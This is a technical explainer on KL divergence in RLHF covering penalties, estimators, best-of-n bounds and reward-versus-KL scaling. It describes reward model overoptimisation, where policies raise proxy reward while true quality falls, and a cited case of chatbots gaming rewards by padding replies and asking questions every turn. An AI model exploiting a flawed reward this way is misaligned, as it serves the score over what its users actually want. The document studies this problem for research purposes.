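# KL divergence from the initial policy as penalty and yardstick in RLHF

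## What KL divergence measures in RLHF, and its two uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses people prefer. The usual measure of how far this training has moved the model from its starting point is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory that compares two probability distributions. Trainers subtract it from the reward as a penalty on moving too far, and they plot reward against it, using it as a yardstick of how much optimisation has taken place.

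### The three stages of RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every response it could give to a prompt. In reinforcement learning (RL) terms, this makes it a policy, which is a rule that sets the probability of each possible action. RLHF starts with a model already trained to predict text from a large corpus, and it usually has three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes these stages for InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3.

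The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the initial policy for RL, which many papers call the reference policy. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) skipped this stage in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They did all their fine-tuning through RL, after a preparatory step that they compare to simple prompting.

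Next comes the reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, with 6 billion parameters, to give each response a score. For every pair in which people preferred response *w* to response *l*, the training loss is

−log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )

where x is the prompt, r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap in score therefore has a definite meaning. If one response scores a point higher than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time; at two points the figure is 88%. Only gaps matter, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary and trainers put it wherever is convenient. (Anthropic's paper calls the reward model a preference model.)

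People take no part in the RL stage. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an RL algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

PPO doesn't limit how far the policy can move over thousands of updates. The reward model is a weak point here because most of the comparisons used to train it involved responses from the supervised model. RL raises the probability of whatever scores well, including odd responses unlike any the labellers saw, whose high scores may be mistakes. This is why it matters how far the policy has moved from the supervised model.

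### The definition and its direction

Write π for the trained policy and π₀ for the initial one. For a given prompt x, the KL divergence from the trained policy to the initial policy is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

with the sum running over all possible responses y. In words: draw a response from the trained policy, divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the initial policy, take the logarithm, and average over many such draws. Trainers then average over prompts as well. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

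Suppose only two responses, A and B, are possible. The initial policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1.

| Response | Initial | Trained | Term in KL(π ‖ π₀) | Term in KL(π₀ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) = 0.53 | 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) = −0.29 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = −0.16 | 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.80 |
| Sum | | | 0.37 nats | 0.51 nats |

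The KL divergence between the same two policies is 0.37 nats in one direction and 0.51 in the other. RLHF uses the first, which Lambert calls the reverse KL in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

If training removes response B altogether, the divergence from the trained to the initial policy is log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the divergence in the other direction is infinite. If training instead introduces a response C that had almost no chance under the initial policy, the divergence from the trained to the initial policy grows without limit as C's initial probability shrinks. RLHF uses this direction, so it penalizes dropped responses lightly and new ones heavily. That suits a reward model whose scores are least trustworthy on text the initial policy would hardly ever write. This direction is also convenient because the RL run already draws samples from the trained policy,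 and the only extra work is to compute their probabilities under the initial policy.

If a trained policy produces only the best 1% of the initial policy's responses and keeps their relative probabilities the same, each of those responses becomes 100 times as probable as before. The divergence is then log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

### Why trainers take the square root

The common term "KL distance" is colloquial, as Lambert points out. A true distance is the same in both directions, and the table above shows that KL divergence is not. A true distance also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. KL divergence can violate this too. For example, if three policies give response A probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the second is 0.020 nats from the first and the third is 0.022 nats from the second. But the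 third is 0.082 nats from the first, about double the sum of those two values.

The square roots are much better behaved. The two legs become 0.142 and 0.147, which add up to 0.289, and the direct route becomes 0.287. The reason is that KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. Whatever probability one response gains, the others lose, so to first order the effects cancel and the squared terms are what remains. Starting from 0.5 and 0.5, a shift of ε in the probabilities costs about 2ε² nats: double the shift and KL quadruples, while its square root merely doubles. Bai and colleagues give this expansion as the reason to look at √KL, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, define a distance d = √KL on the strength of it. (It is still lopsided: 0.61 one way and 0.71 the other in the two-response example. And the argument holds only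 while the change is small.)

### KL divergence as a penalty

In the penalised form of RLHF, the reward for a response y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where r is the reward model's score and λ, the penalty coefficient, is a number the trainer chooses. Averaged over responses from the trained policy, the log term is the KL divergence, so training maximises

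average r − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

and λ works as an exchange rate: the points of reward that one more nat must bring in to be worth its cost.

Go back to the two responses and let the reward model score A at 1 and B at 0. Moving from 0.5/0.5 to 0.9/0.1 lifts the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9 and costs 0.37 nats. At λ = 0.1 that is a bargain. At λ = 2 the penalty comes to 0.74, and the policy would do better to stay where it was. One can work out the best policy for any λ exactly, because the optimum has a simple form:

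π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ )

It is the initial policy with every response reweighted according to its score. In the example, λ = 1 gives A a probability of 0.73, λ = 0.455 gives it 0.9, and λ = 0.1 gives B a probability of less than 1 in 20,000.

Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) says the penalty prevents this collapse, and interprets the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the initial policy is the prior, the reward acts as evidence, and RL with a KL penalty approximates the posterior. This interpretation justifies the penalty but treats the reward as accurate, so it doesn't help decide how far to trust a reward model that is wrong in places. Ouyang and colleagues were concerned about such errors when they added a KL penalty at every token (a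 word or piece of a word) "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

### KL divergence as a yardstick

Overoptimisation is easiest to define with two kinds of reward. The proxy reward is the score of the reward model that training optimises. The gold reward is the score that stands for true quality. Ideally it comes from people, but a smooth curve needs many judgements, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then optimised a policy against each smaller model without a KL penalty.

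Their plots show reward against KL divergence, with KL divergence on a square-root scale. Both rewards start at zero, the average for the initial policy. The proxy reward climbs steadily as the policy moves away. The gold reward climbs with it for a while, then falls behind, levels off at a peak and declines while the proxy reward keeps rising. Overoptimisation is the part of training in which the proxy reward keeps rising but the gold reward stalls or falls. The "gold" model is itself only a model, but the curve is believable because human judgments had produced a curve of the same shape two years earlier, in an experiment on summaries described below.

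Reward is plotted against KL divergence rather than training steps because how far a given number of steps moves the policy depends on the learning rate, batch size and other settings. Two runs can reach the same KL after very different numbers of steps, and a trainer can then compare how much reward each got at that KL. The highest reward reached at each value of KL across many runs forms the reward–KL frontier. The frontier depends on which reward is measured. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but made no measurable difference to the gold reward, so its effect resembled early stopping.

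### Where the penalty came from

The idea predates large language models. In KL control, a branch of control theory, an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied KL control to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on data, froze a copy of it, and then used RL to improve a second copy while penalising its KL divergence from the frozen one. They reasoned that a hand-written reward is seldom good enough to trust completely, and that the data are imperfect too. Their networks generated melodies and drug-like molecules, although Lambert cites the paper for the penalty's first use in dialogue agents.

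*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the KL penalty to dialogue. Its chatbots learned from a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges, with rewards for asking questions and for signs that the human was enjoying the conversation (positive sentiment, long replies, laughter). Without the penalty, training produced a bot that asked a question at every turn and padded each reply to the maximum length with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With it, the bots stayed coherent and became more polite and cheerful. Human users gave them totals of 14.0 to 14.7 over five seven-point scales, against 11.9 for the plain version without the penalty. The penalised bots drew more positive reactions from users than the model they had started from, but their quality ratings were no better. The penalty preserved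 good language but could not make up for a reward that captured only part of what makes a conversation good.

At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the penalty with a reward model trained on human comparisons and a large pretrained model, GPT-2. They used the penalty to keep the policy's responses varied and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, labellers judged only whether a passage was, say, happy, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The same paper includes an early reward–KL frontier. In a test where the reward was a known sentiment classifier, so that the proxy and gold rewards were the same, they estimated the best reward possible at each KL by reweighting samples from the initial policy. Their standard runs fell well short of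 that estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) combined both uses in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using different penalty coefficients and measuring the penalty from a model already fine-tuned on such summaries. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under stronger optimisation human preference diverged from the reward model's predictions until the two were anti-correlated. InstructGPT inherited the penalty from this work, and according to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still have it as of 2026.

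### What a trainer has to decide

Applying the formula takes some judgement. The sum runs over more responses than anyone could list, so a trainer has to estimate it from samples and decide how far to trust the estimate. The trainer also has to interpret a straight line or a bend in a plot against √KL. Gold reward peaks somewhere along that axis, but having people judge every checkpoint to find the peak is rarely affordable. The trainer must also choose the coefficient λ, either fixed or adjusted during the run, unless stopping sooner works as well. A trainer may want to compare PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, but it is far from obvious that comparing them at equal KL is fair. The policy can also change drastically on a few prompts even when the average KL is small. If that is the danger, another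 divergence or constraint may be a better choice.

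## Measuring the divergence during a training run

KL divergence is defined as a sum over every response a policy could give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, there are roughly 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of exactly 200 tokens, and responses can be longer. Efficient algorithms can compute this sum for a few very simple kinds of language model, but in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) see no reason to expect one for transformers.

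Computing the probabilities that the trained and initial policies assign to a single response takes little compute, though. So in practice trainers sample responses from the trained policy, compute a number from each response's two probabilities, and average the results. There are several possible formulas for that number.

### Three estimators

Write ρ for the ratio π₀(y | x) / π(y | x), the initial policy's probability for a response divided by the trained policy's. The three usual estimators come from a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*:

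k₁ = −log ρ

k₂ = ½ (log ρ)²

k₃ = ρ − 1 − log ρ

k₁ is just the term inside the definition, so it is unbiased: over many samples its average is the KL divergence. The trouble is noise. KL divergence can't be negative, but k₁ is negative for any response that has become less probable in training, and when the two policies are close that is about half of all samples. The estimate is then a small difference between large positive and negative numbers, and a batch can easily average below zero. (A negative reading early in a run is therefore not necessarily a bug.)

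k₂ is never negative because it squares the log. It is biased, but for nearby policies its average agrees with the KL divergence to second order. k₃ adds ρ − 1 to k₁. This term averages zero over the trained policy's responses because weighting ρ = π₀/π by π gives π₀, which sums to one. The term tends to be high when k₁ is low, so it cancels some of the noise. Since log ρ is never more than ρ − 1, k₃ is never negative either.

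In the earlier two-response example, the initial policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true KL divergence from the initial policy is 0.37 nats.

| Estimator | Value if A is drawn (90%) | Value if B is drawn (10%) | Average | Standard deviation of one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| k₂ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
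| k₃ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

k₂ comes out 23% too low. k₃ is right on average but slightly noisier than k₁, which is not its reputation. The reputation comes from a test in which Schulman compared two normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005 nats, one draw of k₁ had a standard deviation 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for both k₂ and k₃, and k₂'s bias was only 0.2%. To get the standard error down to 10% of the true value would take 40,000 samples with k₁ and about 200 with k₃. But at a true KL of 0.5 nats the figures were 2 times for k₁ and 1.7 for k₃, or 400 samples against 290, and k₂ was off by 25%. Most of k₃'s advantage had gone by half a nat, and RLHF runs often go much further than that.

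At larger divergences, k₃ can fail outright. Suppose training removes response B altogether, so that the true divergence is 0.69 nats. Every sample is now A, with ρ = 0.5. k₁ correctly gives 0.69 each time, but k₃ gives 0.19 each time, with no variation between samples to reveal the error. The term k₃ adds to k₁ averages zero only if the responses that training suppressed still occasionally appear in the sample. A language model's softmax never produces an exact zero, but a probability of one in a billion has the same effect on any sample of ordinary size. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reject Schulman's verdict that k₃ looks "strictly better" because its bias can be severe and its variance infinite when the tails of the two distributions differ.

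Amini and colleagues tested both estimators on a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned towards positive film reviews, drawing 4,000 continuations for each of 512 short prompts. k₁ gave a divergence of 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when they used one sample per prompt. k₃, computed on whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The spread was so large because of rare negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily and the tuned one almost never did, so ρ was enormous whenever one appeared. The researchers attributed k₃'s bias to numerical instability. Missing those reviews would also lower the estimate, because ρ is close to zero for a typical response at this divergence, which leaves k₃ almost one nat below k₁.

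An estimator that measures the KL divergence well can still give poor gradients when used as a training loss.

### Adding up tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, so the log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens:

log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] = Σₜ log [ π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ]

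Here yₜ is the token at position t and y₍<t₎ is everything before it. For k₁ it makes no difference whether one works token by token or on the whole response. For k₃ it makes a large one. At half a nat per token, a typical token has a ρ of about 0.6, while a whole response of 200 tokens has a ρ of about e⁻¹⁰⁰. Summing k₃ over tokens is still unbiased, because each token's ρ − 1 averages zero given the text before it, and the individual ratios are far tamer. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3_kl_token_estimate*, a function in a library for this kind of training, works on tokens in this way. So the alarming standard deviation of 2.54 doesn't carry over directly to a library that computes k₃ per token. (k₂ is different again: the sum of squared logs is not the square of the summed log.)

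Working with tokens also allows a better estimate. To choose each token, the model has to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and k₁ uses just one of these and ignores the rest. Amini and colleagues use them all. At each position in a sampled response they compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, then add up the positions:

Σₜ Σ_w π(w | x, y₍<t₎) · log [ π(w | x, y₍<t₎) / π₀(w | x, y₍<t₎) ]

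where w runs over the vocabulary. Statisticians call this kind of step Rao–Blackwellisation: wherever an average can be computed exactly, do so instead of sampling it. The result is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than k₁'s.

If A and B are single tokens and the response ends there, the Rao–Blackwellised estimate is exactly 0.37 nats whichever token is drawn. Suppose instead that the response has a second token, and that the two policies agree about it after A but differ by 0.9/0.1 against 0.5/0.5 after B. The true divergence is then 0.37 + 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.40 nats. The Rao–Blackwellised estimate is 0.37 nine times in ten and 0.74 otherwise, because it still depends on the text sampled before each position. Its standard deviation is 0.11, compared with 0.59 for k₁.

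On the film reviews, the gain was smaller. The standard deviation at one sample per prompt fell from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as it would from doubling the number of samples. The estimate takes little extra computation, since the model has already computed these probabilities to sample. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained a Norwegian model with this estimate in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* and call the overhead negligible. The estimate does require the whole distribution at each position, whereas k₁ needs one number per token. Schulman gives simpler code as a reason to store only the log-probability when KL is just a diagnostic.

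### Response length, and what a figure has to state

Longer responses accumulate more divergence because every position adds to the total. At 0.5 nats per token, a 200-token response totals 100 nats and a 20-token response totals 10, so a large total doesn't necessarily mean a large divergence per token.

RL often changes the length of responses, which changes the total KL divergence even when the divergence per token stays the same. If a policy stays at 0.1 nats per token while its responses grow from 200 tokens to 400, its KL divergence doubles from 20 nats to 40, and √KL goes from 4.5 to 6.3. The policy moves right on a plot against √KL, although it is no further from the initial policy at a typical token. Whether this counts as more optimisation is debatable, since the responses may have grown because the reward model gives longer responses higher scores.

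There is more than one way to divide the log ratio by response length. Suppose a batch contains two responses, one with 10 tokens and a total log ratio of 10, the other with 190 tokens and a total of 19. Dividing each response's total by its own length and then averaging the two results gives 0.55 per token, while dividing the batch's total log ratio by its total number of tokens gives 0.145.

| Convention | Calculation | Result |
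|---|---|---|
| Per response | (10 + 19) / 2 | 14.5 nats |
| Per token, all tokens pooled | 29 / 200 | 0.145 nats |
| Per token, averaged within each response first | (1.0 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.55 nats |

The two per-token figures differ by a factor of nearly four on the same data. A paper that reports KL therefore has to state whether the figure is per response or per token and, if per token, how it was averaged. It should also give the mean response length, so that readers can convert between the two, and the base of the logarithm if it isn't natural (one bit is 0.69 nats). The KL divergence in the definition and the usual value for best-of-n sampling are both per response, so a per-token curve can't be plotted on the same axis as either.

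### The value for best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling has no trained model whose probabilities one could look up, yet there is a formula for its KL divergence that needs only n. To derive it, rank all the initial policy's responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let u be the share of them that score no higher than a given response. If no single response takes up a noticeable share, one draw from the initial policy is equally likely to land anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw, and this is the probability ratio that goes into the KL divergence:

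KL = average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u)

with both averages taken over best-of-n responses. The average of log u works out at −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The first term is easy to understand from an example in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. If we sample until a response lands in a chosen subset, the divergence is minus the log of the subset's probability. Reaching the top 1% this way takes 100 draws on average and gives the divergence of 4.6 nats found earlier. Taking the best of 100 draws gives a lower divergence, 3.6 nats, because 100 draws contain a top-1% response only 63% of the time.

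The next table compares the formula with the exact answer for a toy case from *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). In this case, the initial policy has only two possible responses, which are equally likely.

| n | log n − (n − 1)/n | Exact value with two equally likely responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
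| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.69 |

The divergence in the middle column grows very slowly with n. Gao and colleagues reached 10 nats at their largest n, 60,000, and reaching 100 nats would take about 10⁴⁴ draws. They treated the formula as exact, as did most work before 2024.

The right-hand column shows that the formula overstates the divergence here. The divergence levels off at log 2 once best-of-n is practically certain to return the better response, while the formula's value keeps rising with n. The derivation assumes that no single response has a noticeable probability, but here each of the two has probability one half, so most of the n draws are duplicates.

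Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024) explains why with a proof in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*. Each response can be represented by an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is its probability under the initial policy, with the intervals arranged in order of reward. Best-of-n draws n uniform random points and returns the response whose interval contains the highest one. The formula is exact for the distribution of that highest point. Converting the point to a response discards its position within the interval, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence (the data processing inequality). Mroueh uses exponential random variables instead of uniform ones, but this step is the same. His proof also covers responses with tied rewards, provided the choice among them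 remains as random as it was under the initial policy.

The formula is exact only if every response gets a different reward, there are infinitely many responses, and the reward distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. Text can't satisfy the continuity condition, because every response a model can write has a probability above zero. So for a language model and n above 1, the formula always overestimates the divergence.

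The formula usually overstates the divergence by very little. If no response has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a trillion, which is generous for a response of a few hundred words, the gap is at most 0.000002 nats at n = 1,000 and 0.007 at n = 60,000. The gap can be much larger for short or predictable answers. If the initial policy already gives the top-scoring response with probability ε, the divergence cannot exceed −log ε, and the gap grows roughly as log(nε). At ε = 0.9 the limit is 0.11 nats, which the formula exceeds at n = 2. Beirami and colleagues tested some hand-picked prompts on Google's Gemma 9B and found that, for questions such as the capital of France, the formula was already a loose bound by about n = 20.

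For such prompts they propose looking up the winning response's probability ε under the initial policy, and averaging this expression over many winners:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [ log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ] + [ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ] · log( [ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ] / ε )

In the two-response case at n = 4, the estimate is 0.50, while the true value is 0.46 and the old formula gives 0.64. The estimate never exceeds the old formula's value. It is also conjectured never to fall below the true value on average, which tens of thousands of random numerical trials support but no one has proved. On a plot of reward against KL, the old formula puts best-of-n points too far to the right, so best-of-n does at least as well at a given KL as such plots suggest.

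### Errors that spoil a plot

Everything above assumes that the samples come from the policy whose probabilities go into the log ratio. Changing the sampling temperature can break this assumption. Suppose a trainer samples the 0.9/0.1 policy at temperature 0.5, which sharpens it to about 0.99/0.01, but records log-probabilities at temperature 1. The average of k₁ is then 0.56 nats. The policy at temperature 1 is 0.37 nats from the initial policy, and the sharpened one is 0.63 nats away, so 0.56 matches neither divergence. k₃ averages 0.17 on the same samples. According to PyTorch's documentation, k₃ estimates neither direction of the KL divergence when the tokens come from any source other than the policy being measured. The two estimators should agree on average when the samples come from that policy, so a steady gap between their per-token averages suggests that something is wrong with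 the samples.

Stale samples cause a similar error. For efficiency, many training systems generate responses in large batches while the policy keeps updating, so the samples come from a slightly older copy of the policy. If that copy was at 0.8/0.2 and the policy is now at 0.9/0.1, the average of k₁ is 0.15 nats instead of 0.37. Amini and colleagues give the correction, which is to weight each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Over a long response, this weight is a product of hundreds of ratios and becomes noisy. Samuel and colleagues let their samples lag by three steps and treated them as fresh, which is reasonable when the policy moves slowly. For a plot, saving checkpoints and drawing new samples from each is safer.

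The prompts matter as much as the samples, because the reported value is an average over prompts. If a policy has moved 5 nats on factual questions and 40 on creative writing, the same checkpoint gives 22.5 nats on an even mix and 12 on a mix with 80% factual questions. Two runs are comparable only on the same held-out prompts, with the same limit on response length. Taking the square root before averaging also gives a different result from taking it after. For the even mix, the average of the roots is 4.3 and the root of the average is 4.7.

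The reference model may change during training. ProRL, a training method that Liu and colleagues discuss, periodically resets it so that the penalty doesn't hold the policy back. If the reset makes the current policy the new reference, the logged KL drops to zero and then measures divergence from that policy. Adding up the KL values from each stretch between resets doesn't give the divergence from the initial policy, since KL divergence violates the triangle inequality. To measure that, the trainer has to keep the initial policy and compare the current one with it on fresh samples.

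## Plotting reward against the square root of KL

A trainer who has a KL value for each checkpoint can plot reward against it. When Bai and colleagues did this with √KL on the horizontal axis, the proxy reward rose along a nearly straight line for much of each training run. A trainer can extend such a line, compare its slope with another run's and notice when a run departs from it, but how far to rely on the line depends on why it is straight.

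### Anthropic's runs

Bai and colleagues trained seven policies, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against one 52-billion-parameter reward model. The seven lines of reward against √KL were roughly parallel, so an extra unit of √KL came with about the same extra reward at every policy size. Their penalty coefficient λ was 0.001 and KL usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually took less than 0.1 points off the reward and can hardly have affected the lines.

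The smaller policies gave less regular results. Some of their runs became unstable, and the researchers stopped them early. They suspected that the reward model was part of the problem, because all its training data came from 52-billion-parameter models, and text from a much smaller model looks quite different.

In a second set of runs, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size, and the 52-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. The policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly. So the straight line describes the reward that training optimises, and a different reward model's scores for the same responses may follow a different curve. In another test, scores from a reward model trained on a separate half of the comparisons matched those from the one used in training up to about 150,000 training samples, and were lower after that.

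### The small-change argument

They explain the line by noting that KL grows with the square of a small change in the policy, while average reward grows in proportion to the change itself. Reward grows this way because the initial policy was not trained on it, so there is no reason to expect that policy to be at a maximum. Reward therefore grows in proportion to √KL.

A little algebra also gives the slope. Write the trained policy as

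π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · (1 + ε · h(y))

where h is the direction of the change (positive for responses that become more probable, negative for the others) and ε is its size. Under the initial policy h must average zero, or the new probabilities wouldn't sum to one, and we can scale it to have a variance of one. The average reward then rises by exactly ε times the covariance of r and h, which is ε · σ · corr(r, h). Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the initial policy's responses to the prompt, and no longer the logistic function. The KL divergence is about ε²/2 when ε is small, so ε is about √(2 · KL), and

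reward gain ≈ √(2 · KL) · σ · corr(r, h)

In the two-response example, with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, σ is 0.5 and the correlation is 1. Raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, and the formula's predicted gain of 0.10 matches the true gain. At a probability of 0.9, the formula predicts a gain of 0.43, but the true gain is 0.40. At a probability of 1, it predicts 0.59, but the true gain is 0.50, so the curve of true gain bends below the formula's straight line.

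The correlation measures how efficiently training increases reward as KL grows. If training changes only the tone of the responses, and tone doesn't affect the reward model's score, KL grows but the reward doesn't change. The most efficient direction is the reward, shifted and rescaled, and for large λ the optimal policy π₀ · exp(r/λ) moves in this direction.

Parallel lines mean that σ times the correlation was about the same for all seven policies. This doesn't follow from the argument, since a 13-million-parameter model and a 52-billion-parameter model could easily produce responses whose scores have different spreads.

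### Can a small-change argument hold at tens of nats?

Bai and colleagues took the straight lines as a sign that most of RLHF training stays in the small-change regime. That is hard to reconcile with the KL values. At 50 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, times as probable as it was under the initial policy. The formula then gives ε = 10, which would make the probability negative for every response with h below −0.1. The expansion therefore stops being valid for whole responses long before 50 nats.

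Yet there is a case in which the same line is exact at any distance. Suppose the scores of the initial policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a normal distribution, the optimal reweighting by exp(r/λ) shifts the mean up to μ + σ²/λ and leaves the width unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal width is the squared shift divided by 2σ², which here comes to σ²/(2λ²). Eliminating λ leaves

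reward gain = σ · √(2 · KL)

This is the small-change formula with a correlation of 1, but here it is exact. If training instead increases some other normally distributed feature that is imperfectly correlated with the reward, the slope is multiplied by that correlation and the line is still straight. So a straight line is not evidence that the policy has stayed close to its starting point.

| KL (nats) | Reward gain | Initial-policy responses scoring at least that far above the mean |
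|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2σ | 1 in 44 |
| 8 | 4σ | 1 in 32,000 |
| 18 | 6σ | 1 in a billion |
| 50 | 10σ | 1 in 10²³ |

The line is exact at 50 nats only if the scores follow a normal curve out to a region that nobody will ever reach by sampling from the initial policy, as the last column shows.

They may come close because the reward behaves like a sum over tokens. If each of 200 tokens adds a small, independent amount to the score, the total is close to normal. A KL of 50 nats is then only 0.25 nats per token, so the small-change result holds roughly for each token, and the 200 small gains again add up to σ · √(2 · KL). Real tokens depend on each other and real reward models score whole responses, so this is only a sketch of how a weaker form of the argument could hold at large KL.

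The small-change result also applies at each checkpoint, with the current policy in place of the initial one. The next small step then increases the reward by √(2 · KL of the step) times the spread of rewards *under the current policy* times the correlation. If the spread stays constant, as in the Gaussian case, the reward keeps climbing at the same rate. In the two-response example, the spread falls from 0.5 to 0.3 by the time A has a probability of 0.9, so the curve bends because the next step gains only 60% as much. A trainer can check this directly by recording the spread of scores at each checkpoint, which takes no extra work.

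The steps must also point in the same direction for their lengths to add up to √KL. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Equal steps in a constant direction would produce that pattern, whereas a random walk would make KL grow in proportion to the number of steps.

One idea in Anthropic's paper was to extend the relation by replacing √KL with a geodesic length in the Fisher geometry. This geometry measures a tiny change in a distribution by √(2 · KL), an equivalence that *Pulling back information geometry* (2021) sets out, and a geodesic is the shortest path between two distributions. For whole responses, the shortest path is a poor choice because its length is bounded. If the coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities, all distributions lie on a sphere, and no two are more than about 3.14 apart. *Geometric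 Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) uses this picture for next-token distributions. In the Gaussian case, the shortest path has a length of 1.84 at 2 nats, 2.87 at 8 nats and 3.14 at 50 nats, while the reward gain rises from 2σ to 4σ to 10σ. Adding up the steps along the path that training actually took would avoid this ceiling, but the sum would include random fluctuations and depend on how often the trainer saved checkpoints.

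### Is the square-root law false?

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, claim to disprove the square-root scaling. They show that when a policy is exactly optimal for a penalty coefficient λ, its reward gain is

reward gain = λ · [ KL(π* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π*) ]

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. The proof uses the fact that, for the optimal policy, log(π*/π₀) equals r/λ minus a constant. Averaging both sides over π* and subtracting their averages over π₀ cancels the constant. The left side becomes the sum of the two divergences, and the right side becomes the reward gain divided by λ. The two-response example agrees, since at λ = 0.455 the gain is 0.455 × (0.37 + 0.51) = 0.40.

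The result is correct and consistent with a straight line. For Gaussian rewards both divergences equal σ²/(2λ²), so the formula gives σ²/λ, which equals σ · √(2 · KL). The square-root law is therefore a special case of the formula. The result does show that the law doesn't hold for every distribution of rewards, as the two-response example already did. The formula also contains λ, which changes along the frontier, so by itself it doesn't relate reward to KL.

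Their other result is more useful to a trainer because it gives the whole optimal reward–KL frontier from samples of the initial policy, before any training. The trainer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them, and weights each in proportion to exp(r/λ), where r is its score. The weighted average score minus the plain average is the optimal gain for that λ. The KL divergence is the weighted average score divided by λ, minus the log of the plain average of exp(r/λ). Repeating this for a range of λ traces the curve, much as Ziegler and colleagues did for their sentiment task.

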